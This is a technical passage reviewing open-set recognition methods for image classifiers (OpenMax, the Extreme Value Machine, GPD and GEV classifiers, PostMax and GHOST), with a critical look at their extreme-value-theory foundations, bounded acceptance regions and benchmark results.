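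Bendale and Boult also hoped that the activations would be hard to imitate. To fool OpenMax, an adversarial image has to keep the right relative scores for the 999 other classes as well as a high score for its target. They hoped that an image meeting all these conditions would also look like the target to a person. In one example, they altered an image of a hammerhead shark so that softmax labelled it a scuba diver. OpenMax rejected the altered image, then accepted it as a hammerhead after it was slightly blurred. They expected the method to miss a change from one shark to a similar one, and they ran no systematic test on adversarial images because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose.

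Images built to match the features of a target have since defeated OpenMax. In a 2019 survey written with other colleagues, Boult conceded that OpenMax limits open space risk in feature space but not in input space. Ordinary unknown classes expose the same weakness without an attacker. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* that a method applied after training cannot undo damage to the features, so it cannot separate known and unknown classes that overlap in feature space.

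### Variants of OpenMax

Later versions changed the distance, the quantity behind the Weibull fit, or the network itself. Bisgin and colleagues used an implementation from the software package VAST that measures cosine distance in the layer before the class activations and multiplies it by a constant to make the class models more compact. If the constant also multiplied the distances of new inputs, it would have no effect, because the Weibull scale would absorb it. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, so the bound no longer holds, even for positive activations. In the three-class example, (10, 1, 1) and (1000, 100, 100) both have a cosine distance of 0.01 from the first mean. Bendale and Boult had tried cosine distance and noted that it lacks the compact abating property. In their tests it performed only marginally worse than the mixture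 of Euclidean and cosine distance that they chose, which suggests that the property had little effect on the results.

*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2023) describes a method that does not use mean vectors or distances. It returns to meta-recognition, treating the largest activation of a correctly classified image as the match score and the others as non-match scores, and fits Weibull curves to such scores. Lyu and colleagues present it as more effective than earlier post-processing methods. It is also simpler, because it does not require storing a mean for each class or choosing a distance. However, a score can be high far from all the training data, which is why Bendale and Boult had moved from scores to distances. The CAP argument therefore gives no bound on MetaMax's open space risk.

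Poojan Oza and Vishal Patel took a different approach in *C2AE* (2019), which uses a class-conditioned autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that rebuilds it. In C2AE, the encoder comes from an ordinary classifier, and the decoder receives a class label along with the compressed image. During training, the decoder learns to reproduce the input when the label is right and to produce an image of the other class when the label is wrong. Oza and Patel then use extreme value theory to model the tails of the reconstruction errors for right and wrong labels and to choose a threshold between them. For a new image, the program tries every known label and rejects the image if even the smallest error is above the threshold.

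This makes the decision depend directly on the pixels again. An unknown image whose features match those of a known class can still be rejected, because the decoder will tend to reconstruct an image of the known class, which will differ from the input. Every accepted image must lie within a fixed distance of an image the decoder can produce, a condition that OpenMax does not impose. The amount of protection depends on the decoder, since one that reconstructs unfamiliar images well will also produce small errors for unknown classes.

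## The Extreme Value Machine and the classifiers built to correct it

OpenMax summarises each class by a single mean, whereas the Extreme Value Machine (EVM) of Rudd and colleagues keeps many training examples and puts a ball around each, so a class can have any shape. The radius of each ball depends on how far away the other known classes are. Vignotto and Engelke (2020), in *Extreme value theory for anomaly detection*, argue that these distances are a poor guide to unknown classes. They propose two classifiers that pool the known classes and use only how close a new input is to the training examples around it.

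### Half the distance to the nearest rivals

Let $x_i$ be a training example and $x_j$ an example of a different class. A boundary halfway between them lies at distance $m_{ij}=\tfrac12\|x_i-x_j\|$ from $x_i$. The margin of $x_i$ is the smallest $m_{ij}$ over all such $x_j$. Because this single value would change with a different training set, Rudd and colleagues fit a distribution to the $\tau$ smallest values of $m_{ij}$, where $\tau$ is the tail size.

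Rudd and colleagues derive the form of the curve from their margin distribution theorem. The theorem assumes that there are many examples of the other classes and that the smallest half-distance has a continuous, non-degenerate limiting distribution. The proof negates the half-distances, which turns the minimum into a maximum, and then applies the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Negated distances cannot exceed zero, so Rudd and colleagues conclude that the limit is a reversed Weibull, which becomes an ordinary Weibull when the sign is changed back. This conclusion needs a further assumption, because an upper bound excludes the Fréchet type but not the Gumbel. For example, if the probability of a half-distance below $d$ shrinks like $e^{-1/d}$ near zero, the limit is a Gumbel.

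With the fitted scale $\lambda_i$ and shape $\kappa_i$, the inclusion function of $x_i$ is

$$\Psi_i(x)=\exp\left\{-\left(\frac{\|x_i-x\|}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right\}.$$

Rudd and colleagues interpret $\Psi_i(x)$ as the probability that $x$ does not lie beyond the margin of $x_i$. It equals 1 at $x_i$ and falls to zero with distance. The score of a class is the largest $\Psi_i(x)$ among its examples. The EVM assigns $x$ to the class with the highest score, or rejects $x$ if that score is below a threshold $\delta$. Rudd and colleagues also tried averaging the $k$ largest values in each class, which improved accuracy by only 1–2%.

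### A bounded region, and how little the bound says

The inequality $\Psi_i(x)\ge\delta$ holds exactly when $x$ lies within

$$r_i=\lambda_i\left(\ln\frac1\delta\right)^{1/\kappa_i}$$

of $x_i$. With scale 1, shape 2 and threshold 0.1, the radius is $\sqrt{\ln 10}=1.52$. The accepted region is therefore a union of finitely many balls, and its volume is at most the sum of theirs. Averaging the $k$ largest values can only shrink it, since an average cannot exceed the largest value. Unlike the proof for OpenMax, this argument has no gap, and it does not depend on the Weibull fit being any good.

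However, requiring a finite volume rules out very little in the 4,096-dimensional feature space that Rudd and colleagues used for photographs. A ball's volume grows as the 4,096th power of its radius, so a radius 1% larger gives about $5\times10^{17}$ times the volume. Rudd and colleagues searched thresholds from 0.05 to 0.3 in that experiment. The region is bounded at every threshold in this range, but with a Weibull shape parameter of 2, moving from one end to the other changes the radius by a factor of 1.58 and the volume by a factor of about $10^{811}$.

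High dimension also makes half-distances too short. Suppose two known classes are Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate and centres 40 units apart. A plane halfway between the centres separates them almost perfectly. But two members of the same class are typically 90.5 units apart, and two members of different classes only 99, so the half-distances are about 49.5. A new member of either class is about 90 units from every training example and therefore lies outside all the balls. The centres would have to be about 157 units apart for the half-distance to reach 90.5. Real features vary in far fewer independent directions, so the effect should be weaker, but Rudd and colleagues found that Euclidean distance worked poorly on deep features.

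Rudd and colleagues switched to cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Halving a cosine distance is a milder step than halving a Euclidean distance, since for vectors of length 1 it reduces the Euclidean distance only by a factor of $\sqrt2$. But, as with OpenMax, the accepted region is unbounded, because each ball becomes a cone that starts at the origin and extends forever. An example at (10, 0) that accepts inputs up to a cosine distance of 0.3 accepts everything within 45.6 degrees of the first axis, including (1000, 0). The version of the EVM tested on photographs therefore lacks the bounded region that the formula guarantees for Euclidean distance. Cosine distance also ignores the length of feature vectors, which is useful information. According to *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh,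 Bisgin and colleagues, 2026), inputs from unknown classes tend to have shorter feature vectors than those from known classes.

### Keeping only some of the balls

Storing a ball for every training example makes classification slow, and many of the balls overlap. An example $x_j$ is redundant if another example $x_i$ of the same class covers it, meaning that $\Psi_i(x_j)\ge\varsigma$, with $\varsigma$ set to 0.5. The EVM looks for the smallest subset that covers every example of the class. Rudd and colleagues call the examples in this subset extreme vectors.

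This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so the program uses a greedy approximation that repeatedly takes the example covering the most others not yet covered. For a class of $N$ examples, the result is at most $1+\ln N$ times as large as the smallest cover. With scale 1 and shape 2, a dropped example lies within 0.83 units of a retained one, inside the acceptance radius of 1.52. More generally, if the score is the plain maximum, every training example keeps a score of at least 0.5 for its own class, so the reduction causes no false rejection in the training set when $\delta\le0.5$.

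A complete cover has to include any example that no other example covers, so it keeps isolated outliers. Rudd and colleagues had expected the cover to leave outliers out, or to add them very late, because an outlier covers few other examples. Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines*, found that the original reduction is sensitive to outliers and produces scattered decision boundaries. Their version keeps a fixed number of examples per class, choosing those with the largest total inclusion probability over the rest of the class. With 10 examples kept in each of 50 known classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, it identified more known images than the original at false alarm rates of 10% and 1%, and about as many at 0.1%.

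A user can also lower $\varsigma$ to fit a memory budget. On the letter data with no unknown classes, Rudd and colleagues got 96% accuracy with all training examples, about the same with 40% of them, and 92% with 10%.

### Letters, digits, faces and ImageNet

On OLETTER, the test with 15 known letters and up to 11 unknown ones, the EVM scored slightly below the W-SVM and above the other methods that Rudd and colleagues compared. They set the threshold to half the openness, as in the earlier tests. The EVM's main advantage was its smaller model, which stored fewer than half of the training examples. The support vector machines stored more vectors in total than there were training examples, because the classifiers for different letters stored many of the same vectors.

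Geng and colleagues later compared the methods using thresholds chosen only from known classes, with about a third of these treated as unknown. The table gives F-measures in percent, averaged over five random choices of known classes. Openness follows their corrected formula.

| Data | Openness | EVM | W-SVM | $P_I$-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0% | 96.6 | 95.6 | 96.9 |
| Letters | 25% | 82.8 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
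| Handwritten digits | 0% | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 18% | 92.9 | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| Faces | 0% | 68.9 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| Faces | 35% | 46.6 | 83.4 | 86.6 |

The EVM does well on digits but performs badly on faces. On faces it is far behind even at an openness of zero, where the test includes no unknown people, so it must be rejecting or misidentifying many known ones. Short half-distances could explain this, because two photographs of one person can easily differ by more than half the distance to a photograph of somebody else.

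In a much larger experiment on ImageNet, Rudd and colleagues trained on 50 classes of photographs, then added 50 at a time until they reached 200, and tested each stage with 0 to 200 unknown classes. The features came from AlexNet's fc7 layer, just before the class activations. The EVM beat Bendale and Boult's nearest non-outlier classifier by a wide margin in accuracy and F-measure, and the gap grew as classes were added. After the last stage, the EVM stored 74,845 of 255,224 training examples, or 29%.

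This evidence is weaker than it looks. The nearest non-outlier algorithm was the only competitor to finish. A third method, based on kernel density estimates, processed fewer than 40 examples in 24 hours, and Rudd and colleagues estimated that it would need about 18 years. They did not test a plain threshold on nearest-neighbour distance. In addition, the usual pretrained AlexNet was trained on labelled images of all 1,000 competition classes. If Rudd and colleagues used it, the features had already been trained to separate the supposedly unknown classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues train their networks from scratch to prevent this leak.

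### A tail of 33,998 points

Rudd and colleagues attribute most of the variation in the EVM's performance to the tail size, and they concede that extreme value theory provides no principled way to choose it. They chose it by cross-class validation, which withholds some known classes and treats them as unknown. This gave a tail size of 75 on OLETTER and 33,998 on ImageNet, the latter being about half of the 64,817 training examples in the first batch.

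They call the result surprising but defend it. A space with 4,096 dimensions has many more directions in which boundary points can lie than one with 16, so they suggest dividing the tail size by the number of dimensions and the number of classes. For ImageNet this gives $33{,}998/(4{,}096\times50)=0.17$. They also report 0.17 for OLETTER, but dividing its tail size of 75 by 16 dimensions and 15 training classes gives 0.31. The result is close to 0.17 only if the calculation uses all 26 letters, 11 of which were absent from training.

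The rule also fails on other data. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017), by Manuel Günther and colleagues, treats both the tail size and the factor of 0.5 as settings to tune. Koch and colleagues used its values, a tail of 75 and a factor of 0.5, for faces with 128 features and for CIFAR-100 with 1,024. At 0.17 points per dimension per class, CIFAR-100 with 50 known classes would need a tail of about 8,700 points, but Koch and colleagues trained on about 2,400 images.

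Even if the rule worked, it would not justify the fit. Each Weibull curve describes a one-dimensional sample of half-distances, and the limit theorems require the tail to be a small part of that sample, regardless of the original space's dimension. A typical example in the first batch had about 63,500 examples from other classes to compare against, so the fit covered more than half of them.

The large tail probably works instead by enlarging the balls, which can compensate for half-distances that are too short. A curve fitted to the $\tau$ smallest half-distances describes a typical member of that group, not the smallest one. If the fit is good, $\Psi_i$ is still close to 1 at the margin, where Rudd and colleagues intended it to be near zero, and falls to 0.1 only at the half-distance that 90% of the group lies within. With a tail of 75, the ball reaches the half-distance of roughly the 68th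 nearest rival, and with a tail of 33,998, that of roughly the 30,600th. On this reading, cross-class validation was tuning a radius, and the $\tau$ it selected is not evidence of where the extremes of the data begin.

A large tail also takes more computation to update. When new data arrive, Koch and colleagues refit a ball only if a new example of another class is closer than the farthest point in its tail. On a subset of the MNIST digits, with batches of five, they refitted 0.56% of the balls for a tail of 5 and 20% for a tail of 250. With batches of 250 and a tail of 250, they refitted almost all of them.

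### What distances between known classes can tell

Vignotto and Engelke raise four objections, two of which concern the curve. The EVM's Weibull has no shift, so it assumes that half-distances can be arbitrarily close to zero, which is true only if the classes overlap. Between two separated classes, no half-distance can be smaller than half the gap. A Weibull fitted without a shift then approximates the gap with a high shape parameter. Suppose classes A and B of the earlier example each have 1,000 Gaussian examples. Around B's centre, the 75 smallest half-distances run from about 7 to 8.7, and the fitted shape is about 30. Rudd and colleagues report that most of their fitted shapes are well above 2.

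They also object that a curve fitted to the most extreme values should be a generalized Pareto distribution rather than a Weibull, and this objection applies to meta-recognition too.

They also object that Rudd and colleagues give no procedure for choosing $\delta$ to achieve a stated rate of false rejections. A user can easily fix this by scoring held-out members of the known classes and setting $\delta$ accordingly.

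The remaining objection, which Vignotto and Engelke consider the most important, is that the EVM gives an unearned advantage to a class that is far from the others. In the example with A and B, whose centres are 20 units apart, the ball around B's centre has a radius of about 9 at a threshold of 0.1. If A moves away until the centres are 200 units apart, the radius grows to about 99. The EVM then accepts an unknown class centred 90 units from B's centre as B, even though B's own examples have not changed and all lie within about 7 units of its centre.

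They tested this with three known classes in the plane, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and 600 training examples in total. The 800 test examples included a fourth class, clearly separated from the rest but closer to one known class than the other two were. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random unknown input looks more novel than a random known one. The EVM reached 0.853, while their own two classifiers reached 0.997 and 0.999. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, so a better choice of $\delta$ could not have improved the EVM's result.

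Known classes are informative about unknown ones when both come from the same source. In OLETTER, the known letters are chosen at random, so a withheld known letter is a fair stand-in for an unknown one, and typical distances between known letters indicate how far away an unknown letter will be. The same might be true of new species in a collection of beetles, but it is not true of a broken sensor or a new kind of network attack. Vignotto and Engelke conclude that known classes "convey no information" about unknown ones, which is too strong as a general statement, and they warn against cross-class validation for the same reason. The EVM's half-distances therefore depend on an assumption about where new classes come from, which the training data cannot test.

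### The GPD classifier

Vignotto and Engelke's main proposal, the GPD classifier, takes its name from the generalized Pareto distribution. It starts from the new input $x_0$, pools all known classes, and measures the distance $D$ from $x_0$ to each training example. If the training examples have a density $f$ that is continuous and positive at $x_0$, the probability of finding one within a small distance $r$ is

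$$P(D<r)\approx f(x_0)\,V_p\,r^p ,$$

where $p$ is the number of dimensions and $V_p$ the volume of a ball of radius 1. This is a power law with exponent $p$. The negated distance $-D$ therefore has an upper endpoint of zero and a tail of reversed Weibull type with shape $\xi=-1/p$.

To estimate the shape, sort the distances as $D_{(1)}\le D_{(2)}\le\dots$ and compute

$$\hat\xi=-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\ln\frac{D_{(k+1)}}{D_{(i)}} .$$

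This is a version of the Hill estimator, a standard tool for power-law tails. Inside the support of $f$ (where training examples can occur), it converges to $-1/p$. Outside the support, every training example is at least some distance $r^*>0$ away. As the sample grows, the distances to the $k+1$ nearest examples all approach $r^*$, so every ratio tends to 1, every logarithm tends to 0, and $\hat\xi$ tends to 0. Both results require $k\to\infty$ and $k/n\to0$.

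The classifier applies two tests. The support test rejects $x_0$ if $p\hat\xi$ is too far above −1. If $x_0$ passes, the density test estimates the radius of the ball around it that contains a share $1/n$ of the known distribution. The fitted power law gives this radius as $D_{(k+1)}\,k^{\hat\xi}$. The classifier rejects $x_0$ if the radius is too large, because the training data around it are then too sparse.

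| Input | Five nearest training examples | $\hat\xi$ | $p\hat\xi$ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the data | 0.50, 0.71, 0.87, 1.00, 1.12 | −0.41 | −0.81 | 0.64 |
| Every distance 10 units greater | 10.50, 10.71, 10.87, 11.00, 11.12 | −0.03 | −0.06 | 10.6 |

Far from all the data, $\hat\xi$ approaches zero and the radius grows without limit, so the accepted region is bounded here too.

For large $k$, $p\hat\xi$ at an input inside the support is approximately normal with mean −1 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.21 with $k=22$. (The published formula has a misplaced $\sqrt k$.) Vignotto and Engelke set the cut-offs from the training data rather than from this approximation. They treat each training example in turn as if it were new, compute both statistics for it from the remaining examples, and put each cut-off at the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile of the resulting values. With $\alpha=5\%$,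 each test rejects about 2.5% of the training examples, and together they reject at most 5%.

Counting therefore controls false rejections, while extreme value theory only suggests what to compute. The count is valid for the training examples whatever the shape of the tail, but it is approximate for a new input from a known class. This is because the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$ enters the calculation for both examples, and because each training example is compared with $n-1 $ others, while a new input is compared with $n$. Conformal tests modify the procedure to get an exact guarantee for finite samples.

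The 5% applies to the pooled data, not to each class. A sparse class that makes up 5% of the training set could supply nearly all the rejections, and the classifier would then reject almost every member of that class. In the earlier preprint of their paper, Vignotto and Engelke mention the remedy of training a separate classifier for each class and rejecting an input only if all of them reject it. This limits false rejections within each class, but an unknown input is then accepted if any one of the classifiers accepts it.

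### When the tail index is not minus one over the dimension

The condition that $f$ be positive at $x_0$ matters because the exponent can change where the density is zero. Vignotto and Engelke state their result for any point in the interior of the support, which can include points of zero density. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) gives an example with three sets of points in the plane, for which the probability that a point lies within distance $r$ of the centre is exactly $r$, $r^2$ or $r^4$. In the last case the shape is −1/4, although the plane has two dimensions and the points come arbitrarily close to the centre.

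Real data often lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the feature space, and then $f$ does not exist as an ordinary density. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note in their review, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, that the tail of the distances then depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, not the number of features. If letters with 16 features vary in only 8 independent directions, $p\hat\xi$ tends to −2 for known inputs, and a fixed cut-off slightly above −1 would be far too lenient. The leave-one-out cut-offs avoid this problem because they adapt to the values the training examples produce.

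Convergence outside the support is harder to guarantee in high dimensions. Vignotto and Engelke's proof shows that $-\hat\xi$ is at most $\ln(D_{(k+1)}/r^*)$, where $D_{(k+1)}$ is the distance to the $(k+1)$-th nearest example. With 16 features, this bound guarantees that $p\hat\xi$ is above −0.5 only if $D_{(k+1)}$ is at most 3.2% greater than $r^*$. With 4,096 features, the limit is 0.012%. Only an enormous sample would have so many examples at almost exactly the same distance. The support test may still work on smaller samples, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

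### The GEV classifier

The other proposal, the generalized extreme value (GEV) classifier, is simpler. It computes the distance from each training example to its nearest neighbour, negates these $n$ values and fits a GEV distribution with a negative shape parameter to them. It rejects a new input if the fitted model gives a probability below $\alpha$ of a nearest-neighbour distance at least as large as the input's. The method does not require choosing a tail size, and $\alpha$ is the intended rate of false rejections.

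The accepted region is again a union of balls, one around each training example, but all the balls have the same radius. The other known classes affect that radius only through the overall spacing of the data, so an isolated class does not get larger balls.

Vignotto and Engelke present this method as a heuristic, because the fitted values are neither independent nor from a single extreme value law. If $x_j$ is the nearest neighbour of $x_i$, then $x_i$ is often the nearest neighbour of $x_j$, and the same distance enters the sample twice. This happens to about 62% of points scattered at random over a plane. The distribution also changes with the local density $f(x_i)$. Around a fixed $x_i$, the chance that the nearest neighbour lies beyond $r$ is about $\exp\{-n f(x_i)V_p r^p\}$, so the distance is approximately Weibull, with a scale that depends on $f(x_i)$. A mixture of Weibulls with different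 scales is generally not a Weibull. The actual false rejection rate can therefore differ from $\alpha$.

The fitted curve is also irrelevant to the classifier's best result, an AUC of 0.999 in the simulation. The curve is monotonic in distance, so it ranks inputs exactly as the plain nearest-neighbour distance does, apart from possible ties. AUC depends only on this ranking, so using the distance without the fit would have given the same result. The simulation is good evidence against the EVM's half-distances, but it doesn't show that extreme value theory helps.

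### Letters again, and thyroid patients

On OLETTER, Vignotto and Engelke compared their GPD and GEV classifiers with a one-class SVM, the EVM and Isolation Forest, which detects anomalies by how few random splits it takes to isolate a point. The GPD classifier, with $k=22$, had the highest F-measure, and the GEV classifier was competitive with the EVM. All three did better than Isolation Forest and the one-class SVM, even though the SVM had been tuned on examples of unknown letters.

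These F-measures count a correctly rejected unknown letter as a success, whereas Rudd and colleagues count correctly named known letters, so the two sets of results are not comparable. Following Rudd and colleagues, Vignotto and Engelke set every threshold from the openness of the test instead of using the leave-one-out cut-offs. Their experiment therefore did not test how well those cut-offs control false rejections.

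Their medical example treats healthy people as the known class and patients with an underactive thyroid as unknown. The data include 21 features for each person. The training set had 6,416 healthy people, and the test set had 250 healthy people and 250 patients. The EVM cannot handle this task because there are no half-distances to measure with only one known class.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPD classifier | 0.931 |
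| One-class SVM | 0.912 |
| GEV classifier | 0.897 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.760 |

With 250 people in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.92 is about 0.013, so the ranking of the top three is uncertain. Vignotto and Engelke also used the final results to pick the best of five tail sizes for the GPD classifier and the best settings for the one-class SVM. But the GPD classifier's AUC stayed above 0.92 for a wide range of tail sizes, so its performance did not depend on choosing one particular size. As in the simulation, the GEV classifier has the same AUC as the plain nearest-neighbour distance. The GPD classifier's AUC is 0.034 higher, which is the best evidence in these experiments that using more than one neighbour helps.

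### False rejection rates below one in n

Counting is not enough for false rejection rates much below $1/n$, which require the tail curve. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, study this case in settings such as cancer screening, where missing even one member of the important class is a serious error. If that class is the known one, their false negatives are false rejections. Their method adds a safety margin to the largest training score and estimates this margin from roughly the $\sqrt n$ largest scores.

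Gruffaz and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability over the training sample, the error rate is below a bound that shrinks faster than $1/n$. The theorem requires strong assumptions: the tail must not be heavy ($\xi\le0$), the generalized Pareto approximation must converge quickly, and the average excess over the threshold must be close to its expected value. The log-normal distribution fails the convergence condition, and they call their analysis "an optimistic scenario".

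The threshold depends heavily on these assumptions. In a class with 1,000 examples, the 32 tail values that the method uses make up 3.2% of the class. For a false rejection rate of one in 10,000, the threshold must reject only one in 320 of the members in the tail. By the generalized Pareto formula, it must lie 3.4 scale units above the start of the tail if $\xi=-0.2$, 5.8 units if $\xi=0$, and 10.8 units if $\xi=0.2$. With 32 values and an exponential tail, the standard error of the estimated $\xi$ is about 0.18, so the three cases are hard to distinguish from the data and the user has to assume one. If the scores are distances from a class centre, the choice that best guards against false rejections, $\xi=0.2$, also accepts the most open space and every unknown class that lies there.

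## Extreme value calibration against simpler scores on recent networks

A trained network already produces scores that can be used to reject inputs, so a special rejection method has to do better than a threshold on one of those scores. In 2022, Sagar Vaze and colleagues argued for the simple threshold in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* They found that networks that classify known classes more accurately also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. Terrance Boult, who co-wrote the 2013 definition of open space risk, has since helped develop two methods that improve on the simple threshold, PostMax and GHOST. PostMax still uses an extreme value distribution, but the distribution contributes nothing to its reported gains, and GHOST does not use extreme value theory.

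### Accuracy and the largest logit

Vaze and colleagues compared networks with different architectures and training losses, on small benchmarks and on ImageNet, and found that closed-set accuracy and AUC rose together. They then trained an ordinary network more carefully and rejected inputs whose largest logit (class activation before softmax) was too low. This approach was competitive with the best specialized methods of the time. The rejection rule also uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

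The Semantic Shift Benchmark is now a common test. Its large version treats the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition as known and takes images of unknown classes from the bigger ImageNet-21K collection. The unknown classes are far from the known ones in the "Easy" set and close to them in the "Hard" set, as measured in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. Each set has about 50,000 images.

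*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reports results on four networks that partly test the correlation. The oldest, DenseNet-121, is about seven percentage points less accurate on known classes than the next one. On NINCO, a set of unknown images chosen not to overlap with ImageNet classes, the largest softmax probability has an AUC of 0.79 for DenseNet and 0.82 to 0.83 for the others, as the correlation predicts. The largest logit does not follow this pattern. Its AUC on the Easy set is 0.79 for DenseNet but 0.74 or 0.75 for the others.

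### Rankings and thresholds

AUC cannot show whether a threshold is calibrated, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose four known inputs score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and four unknown ones score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The AUC is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 makes no errors. If poor lighting then halves every score, the AUC is still 1, but the same threshold rejects all four known inputs.

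The method with the higher AUC can also be the worse choice for an application that must reject nearly all unknown inputs. In an ImageNet test with closely related known and unknown classes, van den Bergh and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.877 for the largest logit and 0.864 for the largest softmax probability. But at thresholds that accepted 1% of unknown inputs, the logit rule accepted and correctly classified 14.6% of known inputs, compared with 21.4% for the softmax rule.

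The share of known inputs that are accepted and correctly named is the correct classification rate (CCR). Plotting it against the rate of missed novelties gives the open-set classification rate curve. The area under this curve, AUOSCR, again averages over all thresholds. It also cannot exceed closed-set accuracy, so a network can score higher just by naming known classes better. A single point on the curve describes a real tradeoff, but finding its threshold requires the test set's unknown inputs, which a designer does not have.

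To meet this objection, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues proposed operational open-set accuracy (OOSA) in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024). The designer collects validation images of known classes and stand-ins for unknown ones, and picks the threshold $\theta$ that maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CCR}(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{URR}(\theta),$$

where URR is the share of unknown inputs that the classifier rejects. The threshold then stays fixed for the test, and OOSA is the value of the same expression on test data. In most of their experiments, $\alpha$ is the share of known images in the set.

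OOSA tests a threshold that could be deployed, but it depends heavily on the ratio of known to unknown images. The Easy test has 10,000 known and 50,000 unknown images. With $\alpha$ set by these counts, a program that rejects every image would score 0.833, higher than any method tested. A direct check of calibration would set the threshold for an intended false rejection rate, say 5%, and then report false rejections and missed novelties separately on new data.

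### PostMax and the generalized Pareto fit

PostMax first divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector, the network's internal representation just before the logits. Cruz and colleagues had noticed that large networks trained on ImageNet tend to produce longer feature vectors for unknown images than for known ones, whereas earlier work on small data sets had found the opposite. For one ImageNet class, 20 known images had a mean length of 3.48, while unknown images that the network assigned to that class had mean lengths between 5.26 and 5.92, depending on the collection. After the division, the mean scores were 2.64 for the known images and 1.49 to 1.84 for the unknown ones. Multiplying the mean scores by the mean lengths suggests raw logits of about 9 for the known images and 8 to 10 for the unknown ones, so the largest logit alone could barely separate them.

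The algorithm then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to these normalized logits from all correctly classified training images. A new image's score is the fitted cumulative distribution function at its normalized logit, and the program rejects the image if the score is too low. Cruz and colleagues list not needing a tail size as an advantage over earlier methods.

The fit covers the whole sample, so it has no tail size. Cruz and colleagues suggest a threshold such as the smallest correct logit in training, which almost every value exceeds. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem applies only to the far tail, so it gives no reason to expect a good fit here. A generalized Pareto density is also monotonic, so it cannot describe scores that cluster around a typical value.

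*SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on telling closely related classes apart, describes the result as a calibrated probability. Like the Weibull score in the earlier example, the result only shows where an image ranks among known examples. If the fit is good, a threshold of 0.05 rejects 5% of correctly classified training images. Sorting the roughly one million training scores would give the same percentage without a fit.

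The fitted curve also cannot improve the reported results. As with the GEV classifier, the curve doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so the AUC stays the same. OOSA doesn't change either, because a search over validation scores finds the equivalent threshold with or without the curve. The whole gain comes from dividing by the feature length. *COSTARR* (2025), which presents a successor to PostMax, also hypothesizes that the gain comes from feature magnitudes.

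If the last layer has no constant terms, the logit of class $c$ is $\|\varphi\|\,\|w_c\|\cos\beta$, where $\varphi$ is the feature vector, $w_c$ is the weight vector of the class and $\beta$ is the angle between them. Dividing by $\|\varphi\|$ leaves $\|w_c\|\cos\beta$, which stays the same however far the feature vector moves from the origin along a ray. The accepted region is therefore a set of cones that extend without limit into open space, as with cosine distance in OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine (EVM).

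In the main experiment, Cruz and colleagues set the thresholds with 10,000 known images from ImageNetV2, a newer collection with the same classes, and 9,800 images from the Hard set as stand-ins for unknown images. They tested seven collections of unknown images on two large networks. PostMax had the highest AUC and OOSA on all seven with both networks. The table shows four of these tests on a vision transformer called Hiera-H. The last row comes from a second experiment, which reverses the roles of the Easy and Hard sets.

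| Unknown images | AUC: PostMax | AUC: softmax | OOSA: PostMax | OOSA: softmax | OOSA: largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.780 |
| NINCO | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.740 | 0.739 | 0.707 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.745 |
| 21K-P Easy | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.818 | 0.740 | 0.662 |
| 21K-P Hard, threshold from Easy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.634 | 0.673 | 0.583 |

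On NINCO, PostMax leads softmax by 0.04 in AUC but by almost nothing at the threshold it would use in practice. In the last row, it ranks images better than softmax but does worse with its fixed threshold. The same reversal occurs with the second network, ConvNeXtV2-H. Easy stand-ins for unknown classes lead to a threshold that is too lenient for unknown classes close to the known ones, and a better ranking does not correct this. The mix of images also changes, from equal numbers of known and unknown images in validation to about five unknown images for each known one in the test.

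Cruz and colleagues did not run OpenMax or the EVM, which they dismiss as "much worse". *COSTARR* concludes more mildly that neither did much better than a good closed-set classifier.

### GHOST

Rabinowitz and colleagues, again including Boult, give three reasons for abandoning extreme value fits. The fits rely on a small number of extreme examples, so outliers and mislabelled images can distort them. Tuning their settings takes a lot of resources. They also reduce thousands of features to one distance, usually Euclidean or cosine, which the designer has to choose.

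GHOST stands for Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique. For each class $k$, it computes the mean $\mu_{k,d}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,d}$ of every feature $d$ over the correctly classified training images. For a new image, it finds the class with the largest logit $z_k$ and computes

$$s=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{|\varphi_d-\mu_{k,d}|}{\sigma_{k,d}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{z_k}{s}.$$

The program rejects the image if $\gamma$ is below a threshold. The sum $s$ measures how far the features lie from what is typical for the predicted class. A deviation counts for less in a feature that varies widely within the class. GHOST users have to set the threshold, but they don't have to choose a tail size or distance measure.

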